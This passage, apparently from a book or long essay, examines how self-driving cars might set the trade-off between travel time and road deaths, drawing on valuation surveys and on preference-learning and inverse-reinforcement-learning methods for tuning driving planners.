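Here route A scores 0.215 lower than route B, so about 45 percent of people should choose route A. A computer finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

Only the ratios between the weights have a meaning outside the survey. Dividing 0.047 by 0.042 gives 1.1, so the average respondent would accept about 1.1 extra minutes per trip to prevent one death a year. Over 20 million trips, that comes to roughly 370,000 hours per death prevented. The weights shrink as choices become more random, from enormous for someone who never wavers to zero for someone who chooses entirely at random. If careless answers add only random errors, they should shrink all four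 weights in the same proportion and leave the ratios unchanged.

Schoeters and colleagues prefer a model in which the weights differ from person to person. The exchange rate in the last column is that model's value of a statistical life divided by its value of an hour.

| | Value of a statistical life | Value of an hour | Hours per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four countries | €6.19 million | €16.10 | 384,000 |
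| Belgium | €5.94 million | €17.20 | 345,000 |
| France | €5.35 million | €12.90 | 415,000 |
| Germany | €7.35 million | €19.00 | 387,000 |
| Netherlands | €6.29 million | €16.40 | 384,000 |

Germans value a life 37 percent more highly than the French do when the value is measured in money, but 7 percent less when it is measured in hours. The difference arises mostly because French respondents cared more about the cost of the trip. Schoeters and colleagues suggest this is possibly because France has toll roads and its drivers are used to comparing routes by price. A car's choice between two speeds depends mainly on the values in the last column, which are much more alike across the four countries.

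A rate of 384,000 hours is well below the 651,000 that follows from official American values. In the 10 km example, it would raise the best speed from 48 to 53 km/h. But respondents considered only the risk to themselves when alone in a car on a motorway. They valued preventing a serious injury at €950,000, about 15 percent of the value they placed on preventing a death.

### Three prices that should agree

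Schoeters and colleagues estimated the values of time and safety from the same choices. Governments have often taken these values from unrelated studies, one about time and money and the other about safety and money. Dividing one value by the other gives a valid exchange rate only if people are consistent, meaning that they trade time for safety at the rate implied by what they would pay for each.

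Hess, Orr and Sheldon (2012), in *Consistency and fungibility of monetary valuations in transport*, tested this by asking the same people about all three pairings of time, money and safety. The 397 respondents had each recently made a rail trip of about an hour to or from London. They answered five questions in which a faster trip cost more, five in which a safer trip cost more, and five in which a safer trip took longer. Safety meant the number of minor injuries a year on trains to and from London, which varied by up to 20 percent from a baseline of 4,000.

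| | Asked directly | Inferred from the other two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one minute saved | 11.07p | 7.81p |
| Price per trip of 1,000 fewer injuries a year | £3.34 | £4.73 |
| Extra minutes per trip accepted for 1,000 fewer injuries a year | 42.75 | 30.15 |

Dividing £3.34 by 11.07p a minute gives about 30 minutes, but when people traded time for safety directly, they accepted about 43. If the direct answer is right, an official who used the two money prices would put the time value of safety 29 percent too low. Correcting an error of that size would raise 651,000 hours to about 920,000, which would make 40 km/h the best of the three speeds in the 10 km example instead of 50. This is only an illustration, since people may not treat minor injuries on trains as they treat deaths on roads.

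Every row of the table shows the same mismatch because every row uses the same three estimates. Hess and colleagues observe that two of the inferred values fall outside the 95 percent confidence intervals of the direct ones, while the third falls just inside. But the inferred values are uncertain too. If the errors in the three direct estimates are independent, the mismatch is only about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The true margin of error is probably narrower, because the same people answered all the questions. Still, the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the 29 percent figure.

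Hess and colleagues suspect that people keep *mental accounts*, in which money set aside for one purpose is not freely available for another. They also compare their result with a classic finding about bets. Most people would rather have a 90 percent chance of $30 than a 30 percent chance of $100, yet they put a higher price on the second bet, apparently because naming a price draws their attention to the $100. Similarly, people may feel that safety is simply more important when they compare minutes directly with injuries, but not when they think about a fare. The experiment could not show whether this happened.

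People have had the least practice in comparing time directly with safety, though an engineer might prefer that comparison because a self-driving car makes the same trade-off. Travellers pay to save time whenever they take an express train, but hardly anyone has compared a number of minutes with a number of injuries. The rail respondents chose more erratically whenever safety was involved, and most erratically when they traded it for money, although trading it for time was less familiar. The random part of their choices was about 1.9 times as large when they traded safety for time as when they traded time for money, and 2.5 times as large when they traded safety for money.

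### Drivers and citizens

Most experiments of this kind ask people which route they would drive themselves. In *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?* (2017), Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee compared this with asking people what the government should do. In five experiments, respondents chose between hypothetical routes as drivers, or between routes or policies as citizens. They gave safety substantially more weight relative to time when choosing as citizens. *Terechte kritiek op MKBA-methodiek* (2017), a short Dutch article by the same researchers, explains that if official appraisals used citizens' valuations, projects that make roads safer would score better and projects that make them more dangerous would score worse.

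In a master's thesis at Delft, *Scrutinizing Consumer-Citizen Duality Towards Safety and Travel Time Trade-Offs*, Nisa (2018) repeated the comparison with users of motorbike taxis in Jakarta. As consumers choosing between trips with different fares, times and casualties, respondents would accept 5.86 extra minutes to avoid one casualty. This rose to 12.48 minutes when the fare was left out. As citizens choosing between two speed-limit policies, they would accept 16.71 minutes.

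Citizens therefore gave safety a third more weight than consumers did in the closest comparison, and almost three times as much in the other. Including a fare changed the consumers' rate by a factor of two, so the effect of the fare deserves as much attention as the effect of the role. The citizens' figure is also less certain than the other two, because travel time had no statistically significant effect on their choices until Nisa simplified the model.

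Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee (2018), in *The consumer-citizen duality*, then asked people who had chosen in both roles to explain their choices, and identified ten reasons for the difference, half of which concern how people perceive risk. As drivers, people thought the danger to any one individual was trivial, believed their own risk was below average, felt they could control it, and doubted they could tell a safe route from a dangerous one in real life. People were also more cautious for others than for themselves, and they were explicitly choosing for others only as citizens.

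The remaining reasons concern what a government ought to do. Respondents felt bound as citizens by social norms that favour caution. They also thought that governments have a duty of care for the road network, while drivers are responsible for their own travel times. Some wanted governments to build safer roads because drivers will take the faster routes. Others thought that safe roads let drivers take the fastest route without worrying. On that view, a person can consistently favour safety when voting and speed when driving.

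Several of these reasons apply less well to self-driving cars. Some Dutch drivers said both routes were equally safe for them because they drove well, which a passenger in a self-driving car cannot say. Mouter and colleagues raise the same doubt about people on public transport. But Nisa's respondents rode behind somebody else and still cared more about safety as citizens than as customers, so a feeling of control cannot fully explain the difference.

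### Refusing to trade

When a survey asks people to choose between two routes, even those who reject trading safety for time give an answer. In the four-country survey, Schoeters and colleagues excluded 445 people who chose a route that was worse in every respect. A third of the remaining 7,557 decided every question on a single feature. They always took the fastest route (13.1 percent), the one with the fewest deaths (9.3 percent), the cheapest (7.3 percent) or the one with the fewest serious injuries (3.6 percent).

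Someone who gave safety lexical priority over time would always choose the route with the fewest deaths. So would someone who was willing to trade safety for time but only at a very high rate, or someone who wanted to finish the questionnaire quickly. When respondents who always chose by a single feature were asked why, 15 percent admitted to simplifying, and 48 percent said they would take their preferred kind of route however bad it was in other respects. Some of the rest claimed to have an extreme preference, but their other answers often did not support this. In a separate question about money, 244 of the 343 respondents who always took the fastest route put a lower value on time than the average respondent who had been willing to trade.

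Schoeters and colleagues removed 2,030 people who appeared not to be trading time against safety at all. Including them would have made little difference, raising the value of a statistical life from €6.19 million to €6.35 million and the value of an hour from €16.10 to €16.90. Presumably the people who always chose speed roughly cancelled out those who always chose safety, though the average describes neither group.

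People may also make trades they find distasteful. A *taboo trade-off*, an idea that goes back to the psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock, means giving up something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of visiting a friend who lives half an hour away. You would gladly spend an hour on the round trip, and would pay €20 to avoid an hour of travel, but you would be offended if your friend offered to make the trip instead for €20.

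To look for this aversion on the roads, Chorus and colleagues asked 99 Dutch car commuters to accept or reject 16 national transport plans. Each plan raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. In their model, a plan's score is the usual weighted sum plus a penalty τ that applies only if the plan saves tax or time while increasing deaths or injuries:

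V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄ + τ·I, where I is 1 for a taboo plan and 0 otherwise.

The estimated penalty for breaking the taboo was −0.44, compared with −0.57 for 20 extra minutes of commuting a day. People therefore treated breaking the taboo as about as bad as 15 extra minutes of commuting a day, in addition to the weight they gave the casualties themselves.

The evidence for a penalty on taboo trades is thin. The penalty is significant at the 5 percent level only in a one-tailed test, and the model fits no better than a plain weighted sum after allowing for its extra term. A version in which the penalty varies between people gives a clearer average effect (−0.65, standard error 0.26), but the estimated spread is so wide that, taken literally, a third of commuters would enjoy making taboo trades. More plausibly, some people dislike them intensely and many don't mind. The plan with lower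 tax, shorter trips, more injuries and more deaths had the support of 29 percent of respondents, whereas the plain model predicted 21 percent and the taboo model 24 percent.

If people are averse to saving time by adding deaths, this poses a problem for a single number even if the penalty they apply is small, because the penalty depends on the status quo. Suppose cars in a city drive at 40 km/h. Moving to 50 would save time but add deaths, so residents apply the penalty and may reject the change. If the cars already drive at 50, staying there adds no deaths, so the penalty doesn't apply and the same residents may keep that speed. They would then prefer 40 in the first case and 50 in the second, although the trips and risks at each speed are the same in both. No utility function over trips can reproduce both preferences unless it also includes the city's starting speed.

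Wording can matter as much as the starting point. Chorus and colleagues cite a study by Tetlock in which a government spends $100 million less on cleaning up hazardous waste, saves 200 lives instead of 400, and uses the savings to cut taxes and the deficit. Between 35 and 72 percent of people approved, depending on how the researchers described the decision, so respondents probably didn't have a fixed price in mind for the 200 lives.

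### Mistakes at the wheel

Researchers can at least tell survey respondents the times and risks. Drivers have to guess both, and people are bad at guessing either.

People tend to overestimate the time saved by speeding up from an already high speed and to underestimate it at low speeds. The Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson described this pattern, called the *time-saving bias*, and Eyal Peer later connected it with speeding. Increasing speed from v₁ to v₂ over a distance d saves d/v₁ − d/v₂, so the same increase saves less time at higher speeds. Over 10 km, going from 20 to 30 km/h saves ten minutes, but going from 100 to 110 saves only 33 seconds. People who judge by the size of the increase, or by its size as a proportion of the speed, underestimate how quickly the time saved shrinks as speed rises.

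Drivers also tend to overrate their own skill. Svenson reported in 1981 that most of the American and Swedish students he questioned considered themselves more skilful than the typical driver in their group. Such drivers can accept that speeding is dangerous in general and still think it is safe when they do it. The European Commission's *Speed choice* reports that more than 80 percent of European drivers say driving too fast is at least often a factor in accidents, yet many exceed the limit. In *Why were you speeding?*, 25 drivers each recorded a trip with cameras that captured the road and their speed, then discussed excerpts with researchers. They were somewhat aware of their speeding but mostly defended it as usual, normal and safe.

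Both mistakes distort any exchange rate inferred from speed. In the 10 km example, going from 50 to 60 km/h saves two minutes and makes sense only at rates below about 320,000 hours per death. A driver who thinks it saves three minutes would do it at any rate below 480,000. If the driver also thinks the added risk is half its true size, the limit rises to about 950,000. That driver could agree with the official American rate of 651,000 hours and still choose 60, and an observer would conclude that the driver placed less than half the official value on safety.

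Some fast driving does not reflect a trade-off between time and safety. The European Commission's *Road safety thematic report* (2021) states that 67 percent of Europeans admit to having sped on a rural road in the previous month. It gives five main reasons for speeding, which are being in a hurry, keeping up with traffic, enjoyment, boredom and not noticing. Speeding for any of the last four reasons reveals little about how many minutes a person would exchange for a given risk.

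People struggle with very small probabilities even in surveys. Hess and colleagues and Schoeters and colleagues both gave respondents yearly casualty numbers because few people can make sense of a chance of one in several million. These numbers are easier to understand, but respondents may still react to "a bit safer" without registering how much safer. Suppose people would pay €1 to remove a 1 in 5 million chance of death, and also €1 to remove a 1 in 10 million chance. A survey using the first risk would put the value of a statistical life at €5 million, and a survey using the second would put it at €10 million. Schoeters and colleagues note that reviews of earlier studies do find higher values where the reduction in risk is smaller.

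In the survey, only the lowest casualty figures, 1 death and 3 serious injuries a year, were realistic for 50 km of motorway. The figures went as high as 22 deaths and 138 serious injuries because nobody would have given up any time or money for differences as small as the real ones. A car that used the survey's trade-off rate would apply it to risks far smaller than those respondents compared.

People make several of these errors when they say what they want from self-driving cars. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported in 2021 that people wanted the cars to be far safer than the average human driver, partly because they thought they were better than average themselves. Chandrayee Basu and colleagues reported in 2017 that people in a simulator preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did, though they believed the style they preferred was their own. A car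 that copied its owner's driving might therefore seem reckless to them.

### One noisy rate, or several

On an optimistic reading, all of this could be noise around one true rate, and the four-country data offer some support for that. About a fifth of the respondents in the main analysis gave answers that contradicted one another. Excluding them raised the weights of cost, time, deaths and injuries all by roughly 70 percent but moved the exchange rate only from 384,000 to 372,000 hours, as we would expect if the errors were random.

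But random errors should not push people in a particular direction, so they do not explain why citizens give more weight to safety than drivers do, or why drivers consistently misjudge time savings in the same way. Averaging over more people will not remove these systematic differences.

Even a systematic difference does not necessarily belong in the car's objective. Drivers who think they save three minutes when they save two would presumably rather know the truth, and a car that corrected the mistake would serve them better than one that copied it. Most drivers also believe their own risk is below average, and the same applies to those who are wrong. But a person who thinks governments owe road users more care than drivers owe themselves has not made a factual mistake, so better statistics would not remove the difference.

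Researchers could separate these explanations by questioning the same people several times. First, they could ask the same questions again a few weeks later to see how much the answers vary when the questions don't. If the gap between answers in money and answers in minutes is no larger than that variation, it is noise. Next, they could give respondents the true times and risks in a form that people have been shown to understand. Any difference that then disappears was a mistake. Finally, they could put a respondent's conflicting answers side by side and offer a chance to revise them. Someone who keeps both answers and can defend the difference has a rate that depends on context. If the revision depends mainly on which answer came first, the person probably had no definite rate before being asked. Mouter and colleagues did part of this by asking respondents for their reasons.

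Until somebody runs such a test, the most plausible view is that people have a rough range of rates that widens when they make mistakes and shifts with context. That range would be precise enough to rule out a rate of one hour per death, but not to choose between 400,000 and 900,000 hours.

A single number can easily include some kinds of context, such as whether the passenger has a train to catch, but a person's role is harder to include. The same resident may want one speed when booking a car and a lower one when voting on how all cars should drive, and nothing about the trip determines which preference the car should follow. If 48 km/h were the best speed at customers' rates in the 10 km example, Nisa's ratios would put the citizens' speed between 39 and 45 km/h. A designer can express either preference as one number, but first has to decide whether to treat people as customers or as voters.

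## Learning the trade-off from human driving and human comparisons

Engineers who do not want to set the trade-off between speed and safety themselves can try to have a computer learn it from people. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with recordings of human driving and searches for a reward function that would make that driving a good choice. *Preference learning* starts with people's answers to questions like "Which of these two trips is better?" and searches for a reward function that predicts the answers. Either method can return a weight for crashes even when the data contain little evidence about what it should be, so engineers need to know where the weight came from.

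### Inferring a reward from driving

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. A highway driver balances speed against following distance, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and many other factors, and a reward function needs a weight for each. Engineers typically adjusted these weights by hand until they got the behavior they wanted. Copying a human driver's exact path would not work either, because the traffic is different every time.

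Their method assumes that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or having just collided with another car. A policy's expected return is then w·μ, where w is the list of weights and μ is the list of expected feature totals over a trip. Two policies with the same totals have the same return, whatever the weights are. The algorithm uses this fact as follows:

1. Average the features over the recorded trips to estimate the human driver's totals.
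2. Pick any policy and compute its totals.
3. Find the weights under which the human beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. If that margin is smaller than a tolerance ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, train a new policy that is optimal for those weights, compute its totals and go back to step 3.

When the algorithm stops, the engineer can mix the policies it found by choosing one at random before each trip, so that the average totals are within ε of the human driver's. The mixture then does nearly as well as the driver by the driver's own standards. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm needs only a moderate number of rounds. They also warned that the weights it finds are not necessarily the driver's.

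This guarantee is weak when one of the features is the number of deaths. Suppose an expert always drives the 10 km trip at 50 km/h, and the algorithm produces a car that drives at 40 km/h on four trips in ten and at 60 km/h on the rest. The car takes 12 minutes on average, like the expert, but causes about 40 percent more deaths. The difference is only 4 deaths per hundred million trips, which is far below any tolerance an engineer could check from recordings.

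Many sets of weights also fit the same driving. If every weight is zero, all driving is equally good, so the human's driving is optimal too. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this ambiguity by assuming that people choose better trips more often, but not always. In their model, the probability of a trip τ is

P(τ) = e^(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

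where f(τ) counts the features along the trip, θ is the list of weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of e^(θ·f) over all possible trips, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many distributions over trips reproduce the average feature counts in the recordings. This one has the most *entropy*, meaning that it assumes as little as possible beyond those counts.

A computer finds the weights by starting with a guess and correcting it repeatedly. It calculates how often each feature would occur if drivers followed the formula. If the recorded drivers made fewer sharp left turns than predicted, it lowers the weight on sharp left turns. It repeats this process until the predicted and recorded counts agree. Under this model, a driver who loses one point per minute and has an exchange rate of 500,000 hours per death would drive the 10 km trip at 50 km/h about 63 percent of the time. The other trips would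 be split almost evenly between 40 and 60 km/h.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips not used for training, the predicted route matched 79 percent of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 72 percent for always predicting the fastest route. The researchers assumed that drivers balance time, safety, stress and fuel, but their 22 features described only road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. A driver may avoid sharp left turns because they are dangerous or because they involve a long wait, and the weight on left turns combines both reasons.

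A real car can drive itself in difficult traffic using a learned reward. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh and Howington, 2022) reports fully autonomous driving on the Las Vegas Strip, where the car coped with cars cutting in, sudden braking ahead and hotel drop-off zones. This is good evidence that the method can produce competent driving, but a car could do all of this even if the weight its reward gives to a death were wrong by a factor of ten.

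### A weight for something that hardly ever happens

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the self-driving taxi company Waymo searched about 6.4 million miles of driving records for rare events. At the death rate assumed for 50 km/h in the 10 km example, that much driving would cause about 0.1 deaths. A collection of human driving that is large by research standards will therefore probably include no deaths.

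If no recorded trip includes a fatal crash, the maximum-entropy method gives such a crash a weight of minus infinity, because every reduction in the weight makes the recordings slightly more probable. In practice, engineers penalise weights far from zero. The strength of that penalty then determines the weight of a fatal crash, so the engineer has chosen a number that appears to come from the drivers.

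Recordings of human driving can show how people behave in common situations associated with crashes, such as how long they wait to avoid squeezing into a small gap in traffic. But the recordings don't show how likely taking the gap is to kill somebody, and the drivers' exchange rate between time and deaths depends on that probability. Suppose drivers typically wait up to ten seconds. If taking the gap would carry a 1 in 200 million chance of killing somebody, their exchange rate is about 556,000 hours per death. If the chance is 1 in 50 million, the same waiting implies only about 139,000 hours per death.

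Crash statistics can supply the missing probability of a crash. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner already estimates harm from American crash data. An engineer could estimate the risk of each manoeuvre in a similar way, so that the computer would have to learn only the exchange rate between speed and safety. This seems the most promising way to deal with the rarity of crashes in the driving data. But the drivers acted on their own sense of the risk, which may differ greatly from the statistical estimate.

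Even with perfect risk estimates, different rewards can produce the same driving, as *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. In the 10 km example, a driver who always chooses 50 km/h from the three speeds could have any exchange rate between 320,000 and 870,000 hours. The driver could also give no weight to deaths and only want to avoid a fine for driving at 60. Recordings from a street with speed cameras fit both explanations equally well, but a car that had learned to avoid fines would speed up wherever there was no camera. Engineers can partly solve this by recording the same people on many kinds of road, with and without cameras.

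Most versions of the method also assume that drivers care only about average cost. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that each driver minimises one of the *coherent risk measures*. These range from the plain average to the worst case and include CVaR, the average over the worst cases. Ten people in a driving simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. With only a minute of training data from each person, the paper's method imitated styles from very cautious to risk-neutral. It also predicted people's driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was a real danger.

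The better predictions do not show how strongly these drivers want to avoid a collision. A standard theorem states that every coherent risk measure equals the average loss under the most pessimistic probability distribution in some set. A person who keeps a long gap may therefore dislike collisions a great deal, or may just expect the car in front to brake more often than it does. Collisions in a simulator also hurt no one, so drivers may weigh them differently there than on a real road.

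### Inferring a reward from comparisons

Comparisons avoid some of these problems because the researcher chooses the options and can include risks that no recording contains. They also let people show that they prefer driving unlike their own, such as the more defensive style that riders preferred in Basu and colleagues' simulator.

The usual model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is the same logit model used for the road surveys. Here the scores are the rewards of the two trips, u(A) and u(B). A computer again looks for the weights that make people's choices most probable.

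Here is an invented example. Researchers offer passengers a faster trip that saves three minutes but adds a small risk of death. When the extra risk is 1 in 10 million, 62 percent choose the faster trip. When it is 3 in 10 million, 30 percent do. Let a be the weight of a saved minute and b the weight of an extra 1 in 10 million risk. Under the model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the faster trip equals the difference in reward:

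3a − b = ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.490

3a − 3b = ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.847

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2b = 1.337, so b is about 0.668 and a is about 0.386. A death with probability 1 counts as ten million times b, or 6.68 million points. Dividing that by a gives 17.3 million minutes per death, or about 289,000 hours. At that rate, the best speed in the 10 km example is 56 km/h.

With 100 answers to each question, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 214,000 to 364,000 hours. A thousand answers to each would narrow it to within 8 percent of the estimate. Few research methods can estimate the value people place on a death from so little data, provided that the model's assumptions about the answers are correct.

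*Active* methods need fewer answers because they choose each question based on the previous answers. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) credits Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues with one such method, called *volume removal*. As *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes it, the computer keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights. It looks for a pair of trajectories where either answer would rule out as much of that distribution as possible, asks the person to choose between them, updates the distribution and repeats.

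Suppose the computer knows only that a passenger's rate is between 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours. It should offer three minutes for a risk of about 1 in 6.3 million, because the break-even rate for that offer, 316,000 hours, is the geometric mean of the two limits. If the passenger answered consistently, five questions of this kind would determine the rate to within about 7 percent.

Volume removal works badly when people are unsure which trajectory they prefer. If two trajectories are identical, the answer is random and contains no information. But each possible answer still has a probability of one half under every set of weights, so the method counts the question as removing half the volume, the most that any question can guarantee. *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for these methods, notes that later researchers found the optimisation ill-posed. In user studies that included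 a driving task, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart. Choosing questions by how much information the answer was expected to provide avoided this. Letting people answer "about equal" also helped volume removal a lot in simulations.

Questions can also be too unusual. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) observes that the most informative pair of trajectories need not show realistic driving. It addresses this by showing only trajectories that would be optimal for some plausible set of weights. These questions are easier to understand, but they cover fewer of the strange situations in which a wrong weight could matter.

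In most of this work, people compare animations or drawings of trajectories without seeing any probabilities. At the rates in the 10 km example, driving past parked cars at 60 km/h instead of 50 adds about a one-in-a-billion chance of a death per 100 metres, so in nearly every clip the faster car arrives sooner and nothing bad happens. People can judge whether a clip looks safe from things like how close the car comes to a cyclist and how sharply it brakes. A reward that fits those judgements might work very well for comfort and still get the trade-off between travel time and deaths completely wrong.

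### What inconsistent answers mean

In the invented example, the 62 percent could come from passengers who all have the same rate but answer inconsistently. Passengers who have different rates and always answer consistently would give exactly the same results if 30 percent had a rate below 167,000 hours, 32 percent had one between 167,000 and 500,000, and 38 percent had one above 500,000. The figure of 289,000 describes a typical passenger only in the first case. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by asking each passenger both questions several times.

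Plain carelessness does less damage because it weakens all the weights about equally, as in the road surveys. Noise matters more when some questions are harder than others. The model measures the strength of a preference only by how consistently people express it, so answers to a confusing question look like a weak preference. Suppose researchers learn the weight of time from questions about minutes and fares, and the weight of risk from questions about deaths and fares. If people answer the second set twice as erratically, the weight of risk and the exchange rate both come out half as large as they should. Hess and colleagues' rail passengers were even less consistent than that when they traded safety for money.

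When groups with different rates answer the same questions, the single rate fitted to their answers can differ from everyone's actual rate. Suppose, in another invented example, that half of the passengers have a rate of 100,000 hours per death and the other half 1,000,000, and that everyone gives a saved minute a weight of 0.4. The table shows how many would accept each of the two offers.

| | Extra risk of 1 in 10 million | Extra risk of 3 in 10 million |
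|---|---|---|
| Passengers with a rate of 100,000 hours | 72% | 62% |
| Passengers with a rate of 1,000,000 hours | 23% | 0.2% |
| Everybody together | 48% | 31% |

Solving the same two equations with the bottom row gives about 672,000 hours. No passenger has that rate, and the average of the two groups' rates is 550,000. The result also depends on which questions the researchers asked. With risks of 1 in 20 million and 1 in 10 million, the same passengers' answers give a rate of 541,000 hours. With risks of 3 and 6 in 10 million, the fitted weight of a saved minute is negative, which would imply that people prefer longer trips. At those risks, the cautious half refuses almost every offer, and no sensible pair of weights can fit both those refusals and the gradual change in the other half's answers.

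On the 10 km trip, one group would want the car to drive at about 69 km/h and the other at about 44, while a car with the fitted rate of 672,000 hours would drive at 47. That might be a reasonable compromise, but nobody chose it. Schoeters and colleagues dealt with such differences by letting the weights vary between people. This works only if each person answers several questions and the data show who gave each answer.

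Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied this problem in general in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learning program's data, such as who is answering or what standard they apply. Whether a rater thinks like a customer or like a citizen is one example.

When comparisons depend on hidden context, a flexible enough Bradley–Terry model provably ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning against the others. This rule doesn't directly account for how strongly people care. Suppose 60 percent of raters slightly prefer that a car pass a cyclist closely because it saves a few seconds, while the other 40 percent cycle to work and strongly object. The close pass wins the comparison 60 percent of the time, so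 it gets the higher reward, even though the objections may far outweigh the seconds saved.

If hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the ranking agrees with average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Raters who understand how their comparisons are combined may also have a reason to lie about their preferences, as voters do under a Borda count. When rating a fleet's driving, residents of a quiet street might claim to dislike all fast driving more than they do.

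Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, estimates a range of utilities for each option instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that people disagree or are applying different standards. The researchers tested it on comparisons of chatbot replies, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the program was not told which were which. It could explain 89% of the variation in utility for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the mixture, so it detected the conflict between the two standards.

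The researchers then gave each reply a cautious score, near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25 percent of the time. The best new model with cautious scoring did so 13 percent of the time and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The improvement came from the caution, because without it the new models preferred the harmful reply 31 and 32 percent of the time, more often than the ordinary model.

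A car could use the same method to avoid manoeuvres that some raters find dangerous. This would be sensible if raters disagree because some noticed a hazard that others missed. But if they disagree about the value of time, scoring near the bottom of the range gives the most cautious raters almost a veto. The method can reveal a disagreement, but people have to decide how to resolve it.

### Driving planners tuned on human judgements

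Since 2025, several research groups have taken planners trained to imitate human drivers and tuned them further on people's judgements. The ratings that accompany the Waymo dataset, an important resource for this work, cover rare situations such as a cyclist losing control or debris in the lane. For each situation, trained raters looked at up to about a dozen possible paths for the next five seconds, picked three different ones, and scored each from 0 to 10. The public part has scores for 479 situations, or about 1,400 paths.

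In the scoring system Xu and colleagues describe, every path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. If there are several faults, they can deduct more at their discretion. So the instructions largely determine how safety is weighed against efficiency, at a basic ratio of two to one, rather than the raters' own preferences. The raters could also see what other road users did next, so a reckless path that happened to miss everyone may have looked safe.

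A planner's path gets the score of the highest-rated path it stays close to. At 50 km/h, a close path can be about 4 metres ahead or behind after three seconds and 7 metres after five. Speeds from about 45 to 55 km/h can therefore earn the same score, although deaths more than double over that range if they rise with the fourth power of speed.

The lowest possible score is 4, whether the planner takes a wrong turn or hits somebody, so maximising the average score does little to discourage crashes. Suppose a hesitant path is sure to score 9, while a bolder one scores 10 if a gap is safe and 4 if it is not. The bolder path has the higher average score as long as the chance that the gap is unsafe is below one in six. The score can still be useful for comparing planners in difficult situations, which is what Waymo designed it for, but it is a poor reward for learning how much risk to take.

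At least one team has used the rater score as a reward. Its planner, Poutine, learned by trial and error to raise that score and reached 7.99 on the public leaderboard. AutoVLA, a similar planner rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues think Poutine gained more from trial-and-error training mainly because of its reward. But the two planners also learned from different data, and a planner trained to raise the score used to evaluate it should do well.

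Other planners use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which skips the reward function. For a pair of paths, it adjusts the planner to make the preferred path more probable and the other less so, compared with the planner before tuning. In effect, it puts

u(path) = β × ln(new probability / old probability)

into the Bradley–Terry formula, with β controlling how far the planner may move from its starting point. *VL-DPO* (2026) compares two sources of preferences for this method. One is the human ratings, which give three pairs per situation. The other is a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, which makes up to 11 comparisons per situation. After imitation of the best-rated path, tuning on the human pairs gave a rater score of 8.01, and tuning on the machine's comparisons gave 8.16.

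The paper attributes the difference to the larger number of comparisons and to noise in the human ratings. That is plausible, but it means that the better planner learned partly from another machine how much risk to accept. A difference of 0.15 points on this scale does not show whether that machine weighs minutes against injuries as people would.

In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) tuned a planner to be more aggressive. Their system is called TrajHF, and several of the researchers work for the Chinese carmaker LiAuto. To find situations where driving style matters, they used records of human drivers taking over from the automated system, in categories such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". They assembled 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving and rewarded the planner for staying close to the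 human's path. A second training term kept it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Five professional annotators then compared the planner's paths from before and after tuning on 199 clips, without knowing which was which. The researchers had picked these clips because the original planner clearly failed to match the aggressive style. The annotators judged the tuned planner at least as good as the original in 75 percent of comparisons, against 65 percent for a version tuned by ordinary imitation. In one scene, the tuned planner moved into the opposite lane to pass vulnerable road users whom the original had stayed behind.

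This shows that a few thousand clips can change how aggressively a car drives, but not that people want the change. The annotators judged which path better matched the required style, not which car they would rather ride in or encounter as a pedestrian. *DriveDPO* (2025), which tunes a planner towards safer paths, says that TrajHF does not explicitly consider safety. Li and colleagues report a very good result on NavSim, a public driving benchmark that includes collisions, but the model they tested was not trained on LiAuto's data, so its score is little evidence about the aggressive version.

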